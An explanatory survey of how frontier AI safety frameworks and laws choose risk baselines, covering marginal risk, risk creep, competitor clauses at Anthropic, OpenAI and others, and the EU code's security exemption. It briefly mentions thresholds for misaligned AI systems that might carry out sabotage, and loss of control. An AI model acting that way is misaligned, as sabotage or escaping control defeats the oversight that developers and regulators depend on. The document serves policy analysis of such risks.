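# Risk Baselines in Frontier AI Safety Reports: Disclosure Rules and Common Standards

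## What a risk baseline is and why the choice changes the answer

A risk baseline is the situation against which someone compares the risk of a new AI model. The term matters mostly in the safety reports that AI companies publish for their most capable systems, called frontier models. In these reports, companies judge whether a model could help people cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. They often express this judgement as a comparison, such as that the model adds little to what people can already do. The result depends on whether "already" covers search engines and textbooks but no chatbots, the AI models of 2023, or the most dangerous model that anyone can download today. The same model can add a great deal of risk compared with a world that has only search engines, and almost none compared with the present one.

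### Total risk and marginal risk

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Total risk is the whole risk of one kind of harm, from all AI models and all other sources together. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

Marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good figures for the total, but a comparison can be informative even when the absolute numbers are uncertain. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. For example, researchers can set volunteers a difficult task, giving some a model and others only the internet. They can then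 measure the uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model, without knowing how many people in the world want to build a weapon.

Reporting only the increase in risk over a baseline hides the total level of risk. An increase of one percentage point looks the same whether the chance of a disaster goes from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 31%.

Older safety-critical industries mostly set limits on the level of risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Neither industry subtracts a baseline from these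 figures, though each figure applies to a single aircraft or plant and not to a whole industry. These industries also distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any protective measures, from residual risk, which remains after them. This distinction compares one system with and without its protections, whereas marginal risk compares two states of the world.

AI companies make these comparisons under their safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest in late 2023, and by October 2025 Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one. Most are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, such as giving real help with a chemical weapon, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk: training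 it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who may use it, and protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) from theft. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability threshold uses ability as a proxy for risk. A company that knows a model has crossed a threshold knows what the model could do, but much less about who would use it, for what, and with which other tools. The baseline is one way to bring that context back into the assessment.

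### What a model can be compared with

A world without AI is the simplest baseline to describe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from this baseline. It breaks a misuse scenario into parameters and estimates each one first without language models, then with them. The difference is the marginal risk. The estimates without language models draw on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a domain expert reviews every scenario. The procedure fits less well for loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's direction. This cannot happen without AI, so presumably all of the risk counts as added.

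A baseline set at a past date, usually 2023, resembles a no-AI baseline but differs in two ways. It includes some AI, since the public could already use ChatGPT in 2023, and the world has since changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that cheaper laboratory equipment has raised the yearly chance of some attack by 0.4 percentage points since 2023, and that a new model raises it by another 0.3. Someone who simply subtracts the 2023 figure from today's gets 0.7 and wrongly attributes the equipment's effect to the model. A careful analyst would separate the two causes, since using a 2023 baseline does not do so by itself.

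Developers can also compare a model with its own predecessor, which is convenient because they can run the same tests on both. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one in 2024. A competitor's model is harder to use as a baseline because the developer has to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards work, often from public documents alone. Several safety frameworks still refer to rivals' models, and some contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has a comparable model with weaker ones.

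Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, differ from other competitors' models because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. Once a capable open-weight model enters the baseline, it therefore stays there. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a baseline that includes them follows the frontier fairly closely. Developers of open-weight models also compare theirs with closed ones, so each group can cite the other's models as a reason why its own add little risk.

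The last candidate is human performance, which tests whether the model can do the task as well as a trained person. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) that such comparisons need more rigour and openness than they usually get. Even a rigorous comparison does not measure marginal risk. A model that only matches a virologist may add a lot of danger, because there are few virologists, most of them don't want to hurt anyone, and a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once.

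Some of these baselines are fixed to a particular date or set of tools, while others move as new models and tools appear. A developer uses a moving baseline whenever it compares its model with its own last release, a rival's latest release, or whatever people can currently download.

### Five small steps

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% in a world without AI. Five models appear one after another, and each raises the chance by 0.3 percentage points. Under the rule, no model may add more than 0.5 points.

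| Model | Yearly chance of the attack | Added since the previous model | Added since the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3% | 0.3 (passes) | 0.3 (passes) |
| Second | 1.6% | 0.3 (passes) | 0.6 (fails) |
| Third | 1.9% | 0.3 (passes) | 0.9 (fails) |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 0.3 (passes) | 1.2 (fails) |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 0.3 (passes) | 1.5 (fails) |

With the previous model as the baseline, all five models pass, and so would any number of later models that followed the same pattern. With the world without AI as the baseline, the second model already breaks the rule. The chance of the attack has gone from 1% to 2.5% a year, even though every measurement and report in the example is accurate. Over ten years at a constant rate, 1% a year gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one attack, and 2.5% a year gives more than a one-in-five chance.

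This pattern, in which total risk grows through many steps that each look small against a moving baseline, is called risk creep. The term appears in a June 2025 report in the *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Williams and colleagues compare the pattern to a frog in slowly heating water. Bengio and colleagues also warn that successive releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk even when each one looks acceptable.

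Creep requires both a moving baseline and an allowance for added risk, such as the tolerance for "small" increases in the AI case. European transport regulation has long used a moving baseline called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applied strictly, that rule cannot produce the staircase in the table, because it permits no added risk at any step. A new railway signalling system also typically replaces the old one, whereas a new AI model often joins a market where the old ones, or at least the downloadable ones, remain in use.

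The fixed baseline also has problems in this example. If five different companies built the five models, the first would use up more than half of the allowance, and the second would fail even though its model added exactly as much risk. The table also assumes that each model does what its predecessors did and slightly more, so that the fifth model alone would be enough to bring the chance of the attack to 2.5%. If each model instead helps with a different part of the attack and adds its 0.3 points independently, the fifth model on its own adds only 0.3 points to a world without AI and passes, even though the chance of the attack with all five models is still 2.5%. A developer who tests one model at a time against search engines would miss this combined risk. A fixed baseline catches creep only if "risk with the model" means the risk in a world that contains the model *and* everything else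 already on the market.

A limit on total risk, by contrast, doesn't require choosing a baseline. A ceiling of 2% a year would stop the fourth model because its total risk is 2.2%. But it is hard to estimate total risk accurately enough to tell 2.2% from 0.2%.

### Two decisions that can rest on different baselines

A baseline can matter in at least two decisions a developer makes, which discussions often conflate. The first is whether the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The second is how strong those safeguards must be before the company may release the model or train it further. The Frontier Model Forum describes a threshold for each. An "enabling capability threshold" concerns what the model could do without additional safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Forum sees developers struggling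 to choose between fixed and moving baselines, especially when setting this second threshold.

A company can use different baselines for different purposes. According to the Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing its models without safeguards, but allowed a rival's conduct to count when deciding which safeguards to require. A statement such as "we use a 2023 baseline" can therefore be true but omit what the company considers when choosing safeguards.

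The choice of baseline can change how strong a model's safeguards have to be. In the illustrative example, suppose the fifth model is capable enough by itself to raise the yearly chance of the attack to 2.5%. Compared with a world without AI, it adds 1.5 points, so its safeguards have to remove two thirds of that to meet the limit of 0.5. Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and attackers can switch to it freely. The chance of the attack is then 2.5% with or without the developer's model, so the model's marginal risk is zero and by that standard it needs no safeguards. This argument is appealing because strict safeguards on one model would not lower the chance of the attack while the rival's model stays available. But it depends on attackers knowing about the rival's model and being able to use it, which the calculation assumes and which would have to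 be checked against evidence.

A moving baseline also has different consequences for the two decisions. If it moves in the decision about safeguards, the company has at least recognised the model as dangerous and may still have to explain why it chose weaker protections. If it moves in the decision about capability, the model may never cross the threshold that triggers stricter procedures. The company would then release every model in the table as an ordinary product.

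### From open models to every release

The idea of marginal risk came into AI policy through the dispute over open models. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce was under orders to report to the president on the benefits and risks of open models, and studies were warning that they could be used for bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a policy brief titled *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* had already urged people to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed ones or to older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that advice into a method.

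Kapoor and colleagues complained that researchers kept showing that an open model could do something harmful without asking whether people could do it anyway. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. In their six-step method, the analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against that addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that these six studies were insufficient on their own to show increased risk, but that this did not make them wrong.

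Two trial analyses using the method reached different conclusions about open models. The authors judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person and defending against this seemed hard. They also noted that the method could not weigh the benefits of a release against its added risk, cover dangers that nobody had thought of, or get the parties involved to coordinate.

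They were permissive about the baseline itself, allowing pre-existing technologies, closed models, "other relevant reference points" and even hypothetical situations. That flexibility suited a debate about one kind of release, where the main point was to get people to compare at all. It works less well for a sequence of releases, because each released model becomes part of the status quo for the next.

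Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named the two main options. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, as in a world with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found inconsistency about which baseline companies meant. They also warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could let every model look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk became unacceptable. The distinction concerns what a baseline contains, not whether it is updated. A regulator could set a post-AI baseline using the best models of a given day and never update it. In practice, post-AI baselines tend to move because the set of available models changes every few months.

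Even careful definitions of marginal risk differ on whether the baseline includes existing AI. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose, so their baseline includes it. Kapoor and colleagues leave this open. A company can follow either definition and call the result marginal risk.

The most recent example is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It proposes that developers compare each open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, and scale their precautions to the result. A release that exceeds the best closed models warrants the most intensive evaluation, outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them requires standardised tests and shared safety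 guidance, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. Closed models keep improving, however, so a capability that calls for the heaviest scrutiny one year can later fall into the lightest class while remaining just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases compound across releases, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release.

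## What AI developers say about their baselines

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement announced by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

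The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated them. Signatories also had to explain how they chose these thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They promised to tell the public how they carried out these commitments, but could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

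The commitments do not require a baseline. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model. It can compare the model with a world without AI, with its rivals' latest releases, or with nothing, and still meet the commitments. The duty to explain the thresholds comes closest to a disclosure rule, since a full explanation would have to include the comparison. But each signatory decides how full its explanation should be.

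### How rivals' models entered the frameworks

The first safety frameworks barely mentioned competitors. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception in Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only after consulting governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (May 2024) had no such provision.

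Between October 2024 and April 2025, more AI developers added wording about other companies' models to their safety frameworks. Anthropic replaced its emergency exception with a broader competitor clause. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Google DeepMind added a passage about other companies, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks, all three with wording that allows comparison with other companies' models. OpenAI followed in April. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six organisations out of thirteen that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for doing so.

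The figure of six combines two practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had provisions under which a rival's conduct could change their safeguards. In the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks, other companies' models could enter earlier, when the developer judges whether its own model is dangerous. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, which compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues say only that this might include other models. So three companies had a competitor clause in the strict sense, and two or three more had a baseline that could include rivals' models without such a clause.

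The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the same six companies, then the Forum's only members, and also finds no common practice. Frameworks cover only a few kinds of harm, and the Forum's first criterion for including one is that frontier AI must add to the danger, not merely offer a "similarly effective alternative" to tools such as search engines. A baseline therefore also helps determine which risks a company tracks, before anyone tests a model.

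### Anthropic: from an exception to a general rule

Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy limited its own risk but made an exception based on what its competitors did. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The competitor clause in that version, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also committed to keeping more conservative safeguards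 than the other developer.

Anthropic (2026) restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February. The original policy required a set of safeguards for each capability level, and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

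Anthropic explains the change by saying that its previous policy promised acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates how strict the old policy was, because the competitor clause had been in it since October 2024. The new version turns the exception into a general principle and states it much more openly.

How much Anthropic's commitments now depend on its rivals varies with the danger. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says that it will maintain or improve its existing protections, and that it expects to meet its own standard for the whole industry continuously. For models that could automate AI research, the gap between the industry-wide standard and Anthropic's own plan is wider. The standard calls for a strong argument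 that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan consists of research projects, monitoring measures and reports, and the company says that it cannot unilaterally guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

The fixed 2023 baseline that the Forum reported in 2025 now appears as an example in a footnote to the threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

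Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for only one of its four thresholds. The others use different comparisons or none. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons refers to significant help but specifies no baseline. For automated AI research, one test is whether progress has doubled, or is about to, compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The threshold for misaligned systems (AI that might carry out sabotage) describes the system's abilities and its access to sensitive assets, and needs no baseline.

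The new policy makes comparisons more visible than the old one did. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it analyses the "absolute risk" that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. This measure covers only Anthropic's models, so it falls short of total risk, but it subtracts nothing for what rivals have released. The company also promises to say when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

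Further duties apply if two conditions hold: the industry-wide risk from systems like Anthropic's is high, and the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. It must then report

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, as far as it knows,
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk,
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models available or advancing further, and
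- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, but if the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version but must disclose that it has done so. The first condition is the weak point, because Anthropic itself judges whether the industry-wide risk is high. If it concludes the risk is moderate, it can weigh its competitors' models without publishing the four-part account.

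An appendix also makes the rules stricter when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The old clause, by contrast, allowed Anthropic to lower its standard if a rival was careless.

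### OpenAI: old dates and a conditional clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, uses an earlier baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline excludes ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and GPT-4, released in 2023. A new model that merely matched GPT-4 would give novices no more help than the best models of 2023, but might still give them more than the tools of 2021.

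The other thresholds have no common baseline. For AI self-improvement, the High threshold compares a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with their productivity in 2024. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI gives no date for "existing". The most severe threshold, "Critical", mostly describes abilities. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, regardless of what other tools can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold, a judgment that did not require choosing a baseline.

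OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which kinds of harm it tracks most closely. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools (again, for example, those of 2021) and without frontier AI. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria. Meta uses the same phrase, but according to the Forum, it counts other frontier models among the existing tools, whereas OpenAI explicitly excludes frontier AI.

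For safeguards, OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it

- assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
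- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The Forum's summary of the clause combines two of these requirements, as though OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the overall risk would not rise. OpenAI's text requires rigorous confirmation only of what the rival has done. The company only has to "assess" the effect on overall risk, although that effect is harder to determine and the justification depends on it. The clause also sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement. OpenAI's safeguards must stay ahead of the rival's, so it would have to strengthen them if the rival's improved, but the clause does not require it to return to its original standard.

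OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in its ordinary safeguard reviews. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence of their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this review, and OpenAI does not explain where such a judgement ends and an "adjustment" begins. It is unclear whether the company would see a need to acknowledge publicly that the committee had accepted lighter safeguards because similar models were already available. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, subject to redaction, and said in the post announcing version 2 that it would continue to publish its findings with each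 frontier release.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements. It repeats the 2021 baseline for assistance to novices with biological or chemical weapons. The tier below that uses "publicly available information or search engines" as its baseline, without a date. The rules on risk assessment and mitigation contain no competitor clause. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must record why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

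OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the competitor clause remained in place, presumably subject to the newer document's limits on remaining risk. In August, after a security incident and early signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would develop the framework further. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it did not mention baselines.

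### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that the company removed this sentence in September 2025. It kept the argument that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant organisations apply them, and a provision for adjusting the security that protects a model's weights.

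The wording of that provision changed as well. The earlier version, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, let Google DeepMind adjust security if its model was not meaningfully different in capability from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version drops that condition and refers instead to publicly available models with weaker security, so Google DeepMind could adjust security on the basis of a similar model that has already contributed to harm.

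Meta builds the comparison into its risk thresholds, which depend on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A threat scenario describes how someone could bring about a catastrophe. A model reaches the "critical" level if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, which checks whether the harm could still happen without the model. If two models are equally able to help, the test can clear both, because either could replace the other.

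Williams and colleagues quote passages from Meta's framework that suggest two different baselines. In the main text, Meta asks what "frontier AI" would uniquely enable, which suggests a comparison with a world without frontier AI. The definition in the appendix refers to "this particular model", which suggests a comparison with a world that has every other model. The Forum interprets Meta as meaning the second. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

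Microsoft states its baseline more directly. It considers the "marginal capability uplift" that a model provides over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. This is a moving, post-AI baseline, and Microsoft uses it to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Amazon's formula, described above, could be read the same way or as a comparison with search engines alone.

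xAI had published a framework by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues did not count it among the six that refer to competitors' models. The Forum did not describe it, since xAI was not a member.

The table compares the provisions. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on the two 2025 surveys, and a dash means neither survey reports a provision.

| Company and version | Baseline for judging capability | Effect of rivals on safeguards | Date | Promise to announce a change |
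|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Differs by threshold; best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons | Company plans stand regardless; industry-wide standard depends on others | 2023, as an example | Published account if industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on marginal risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Differs by threshold; tools of 2021 for biological and chemical weapons | May lower them under three conditions | 2021 and 2024 | Public acknowledgement |
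| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | – | May adjust security if similar public models have less | – | – |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the scenario would occur without this model | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | – | – | – |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other public research or existing tools | – | – | – |
| xAI, 2025 | – | – | – | – |

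One advantage of a dated baseline, not shown in the table, is that a company can change it only by rewriting its policy, and outsiders can see the edit. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and recording what has changed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists plans to update the policy periodically among the features that frameworks share. Microsoft's baseline of "currently available" tools, by contrast, can change without any edit to the policy, so nothing would prompt the company to tell anyone.

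### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a developer tests a new model with volunteers who have basic laboratory training. The volunteers plan on paper how to produce a known pathogen, and specialists count the steps they get right. The developer repeats the test with several sets of tools. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Tools available to the volunteers | Steps correct |
|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 20% |
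| Best AI models of 2023 | 30% |
| Best downloadable model today | 62% |
| New model without safeguards | 65% |

Suppose also that the specialists believe a person needs to score at least 60% to have a realistic chance of success. No company's framework contains such a figure, and real assessments draw on much more than one test.

OpenAI's framework would compare 20% with 65%. With the model, novices go from likely failure to a realistic chance of success, which looks like meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. The model would therefore reach the High threshold, and OpenAI would need adequate safeguards before releasing it.

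Under the definition in Meta's appendix, a model reaches the critical level only if the attack could not happen without that particular model. Volunteers with the downloadable model already score 62%, which is enough for the attack, so the new model does not reach the critical level. Meta could still rate it "high" or "moderate", its two lower levels. If Meta instead applied the sentence in its main text, and asked what frontier AI as a whole makes possible, the result would be much closer to OpenAI's.

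The result also depends on the order of release. If the new model had been released before the downloadable one, the best alternative would have been the models of 2023, at 30%. Under Meta's test, the new model would then have been critical with the same score of 65%, and the downloadable model, released second, would have passed.

OpenAI's safeguards could still become weaker under its competitor clause. If OpenAI confirmed that the downloadable model had High capability and lacked comparable protection, it could relax its own requirements, as long as it judged the effect on overall risk to be insignificant. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival, which would be easy when the rival's model is downloadable. But OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly, whereas a company using Meta's appendix test would have no lowered safeguard to disclose.

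## What existing laws and codes require

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that affect these documents, although the New York and Illinois laws only take effect in January 2027. None of them requires a developer to state the baseline for its claims about risk, but each regime contains comparisons of its own. The EU's code of practice waives its security duties for a model if the public can download a more capable one, so the baseline changes as more capable downloadable models are released. The three state laws exclude from "catastrophic risk" any information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model.

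### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts prepared and which was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Providers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others have to show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

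The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, each with numbered measures. It reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, under which a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so the definition, read literally, could cover a model one year and exclude it two years later, even if the model was just as dangerous. The Act limits this effect by presuming that any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation has high-impact capabilities.

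Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For these weapons and cyber offence, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. "Lowering" implies a comparison, but the wording does not specify a baseline.

### What a developer has to justify

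Measure 4.1 comes closest to a rule about baselines. Each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must define "systemic risk tiers", which resemble capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also explain why this method keeps the risks acceptable, and add a safety margin because tests may miss abilities and users may get around safeguards.

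Such a tier could use either OpenAI's baseline (the tools of 2021) or Microsoft's (currently available tools). The measure adds a duty to justify the choice. A company that defines its tier as help beyond today's tools would have to explain why this keeps risk acceptable, and risk creep is an obvious objection. But the drafters did not list what a justification must cover, so a company could defend its tiers in detail without stating its baseline.

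The phrase "risks stemming from the model", which recurs throughout the chapter, is also ambiguous. It could mean all the harm that people might do with the model, or only its marginal risk. Other provisions tend to support the first reading. Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, and are not told to subtract anything. However, Measure 3.1 suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market, and does not restrict how signatories use the results.

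Before releasing a model, a signatory must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Measure 7.2 requires the report to contain

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable,
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead.

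A company that used a rival's model as its risk baseline would find it hard to satisfy this measure without mentioning the rival. Suppose it argues that attackers could get the same help from the rival's closed model. That argument fails as soon as the rival strengthens its safeguards, which is foreseeable, so the report should list that event. Companies should therefore end up disclosing that their baseline may change, even though no measure explicitly requires it. A company that wrote only that its model "adds little risk" would arguably not have given a detailed justification, but someone at the AI Office would have to notice and object.

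Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to compare the model's residual risk, with safeguards in place, to its inherent risk, when testers have brought out its full capabilities. This comparison involves no other model. The signatory must also report how test scores compare with "human baselines (where applicable)", across versions of the model, and across test settings. These human baselines do not measure marginal risk.

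The code also requires signatories to describe how they ran each relevant evaluation, which is more useful for finding out the baseline. It lists human uplift studies as one example of a suitable evaluation. In these studies, the baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, such as the internet alone, an older model, or a rival developer's model, so a full description would have to include it. But the code does not require uplift studies, and a developer that relies on automated tests has no comparison group to describe.

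Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether a model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape" in ways that matter for managing risk. The examples are mostly technical, such as a much more efficient architecture, a training method that makes it easier to spread training over many sites, or reasoning that humans find harder to read. None of them covers a model that changes the baseline for other developers, such as an open-weight release more capable than any model people could download before. The list is not exhaustive, so the AI Office could reasonably expect a developer to report this too. That would give the office some of the information it needs to track risk creep across companies, which no single developer's report can show.

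The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories give the office their frameworks unredacted, and their Model Reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish only summaries of these documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. A company could state its baseline precisely to the AI Office and leave it out of the summary without breaching this measure.

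### The security exemption

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models and infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The code does not explain this exemption, but presumably the drafters thought a thief gains little from stealing weights that are worse than free ones.

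This baseline moves without anyone amending the code, because more closed models can fall under the exemption whenever a stronger open-weight model appears. The open-weight model does not have to be safe or to have been assessed. The exemption is stricter than Google DeepMind's security provision because it requires the open-weight model to be better than the closed one, not just similar.

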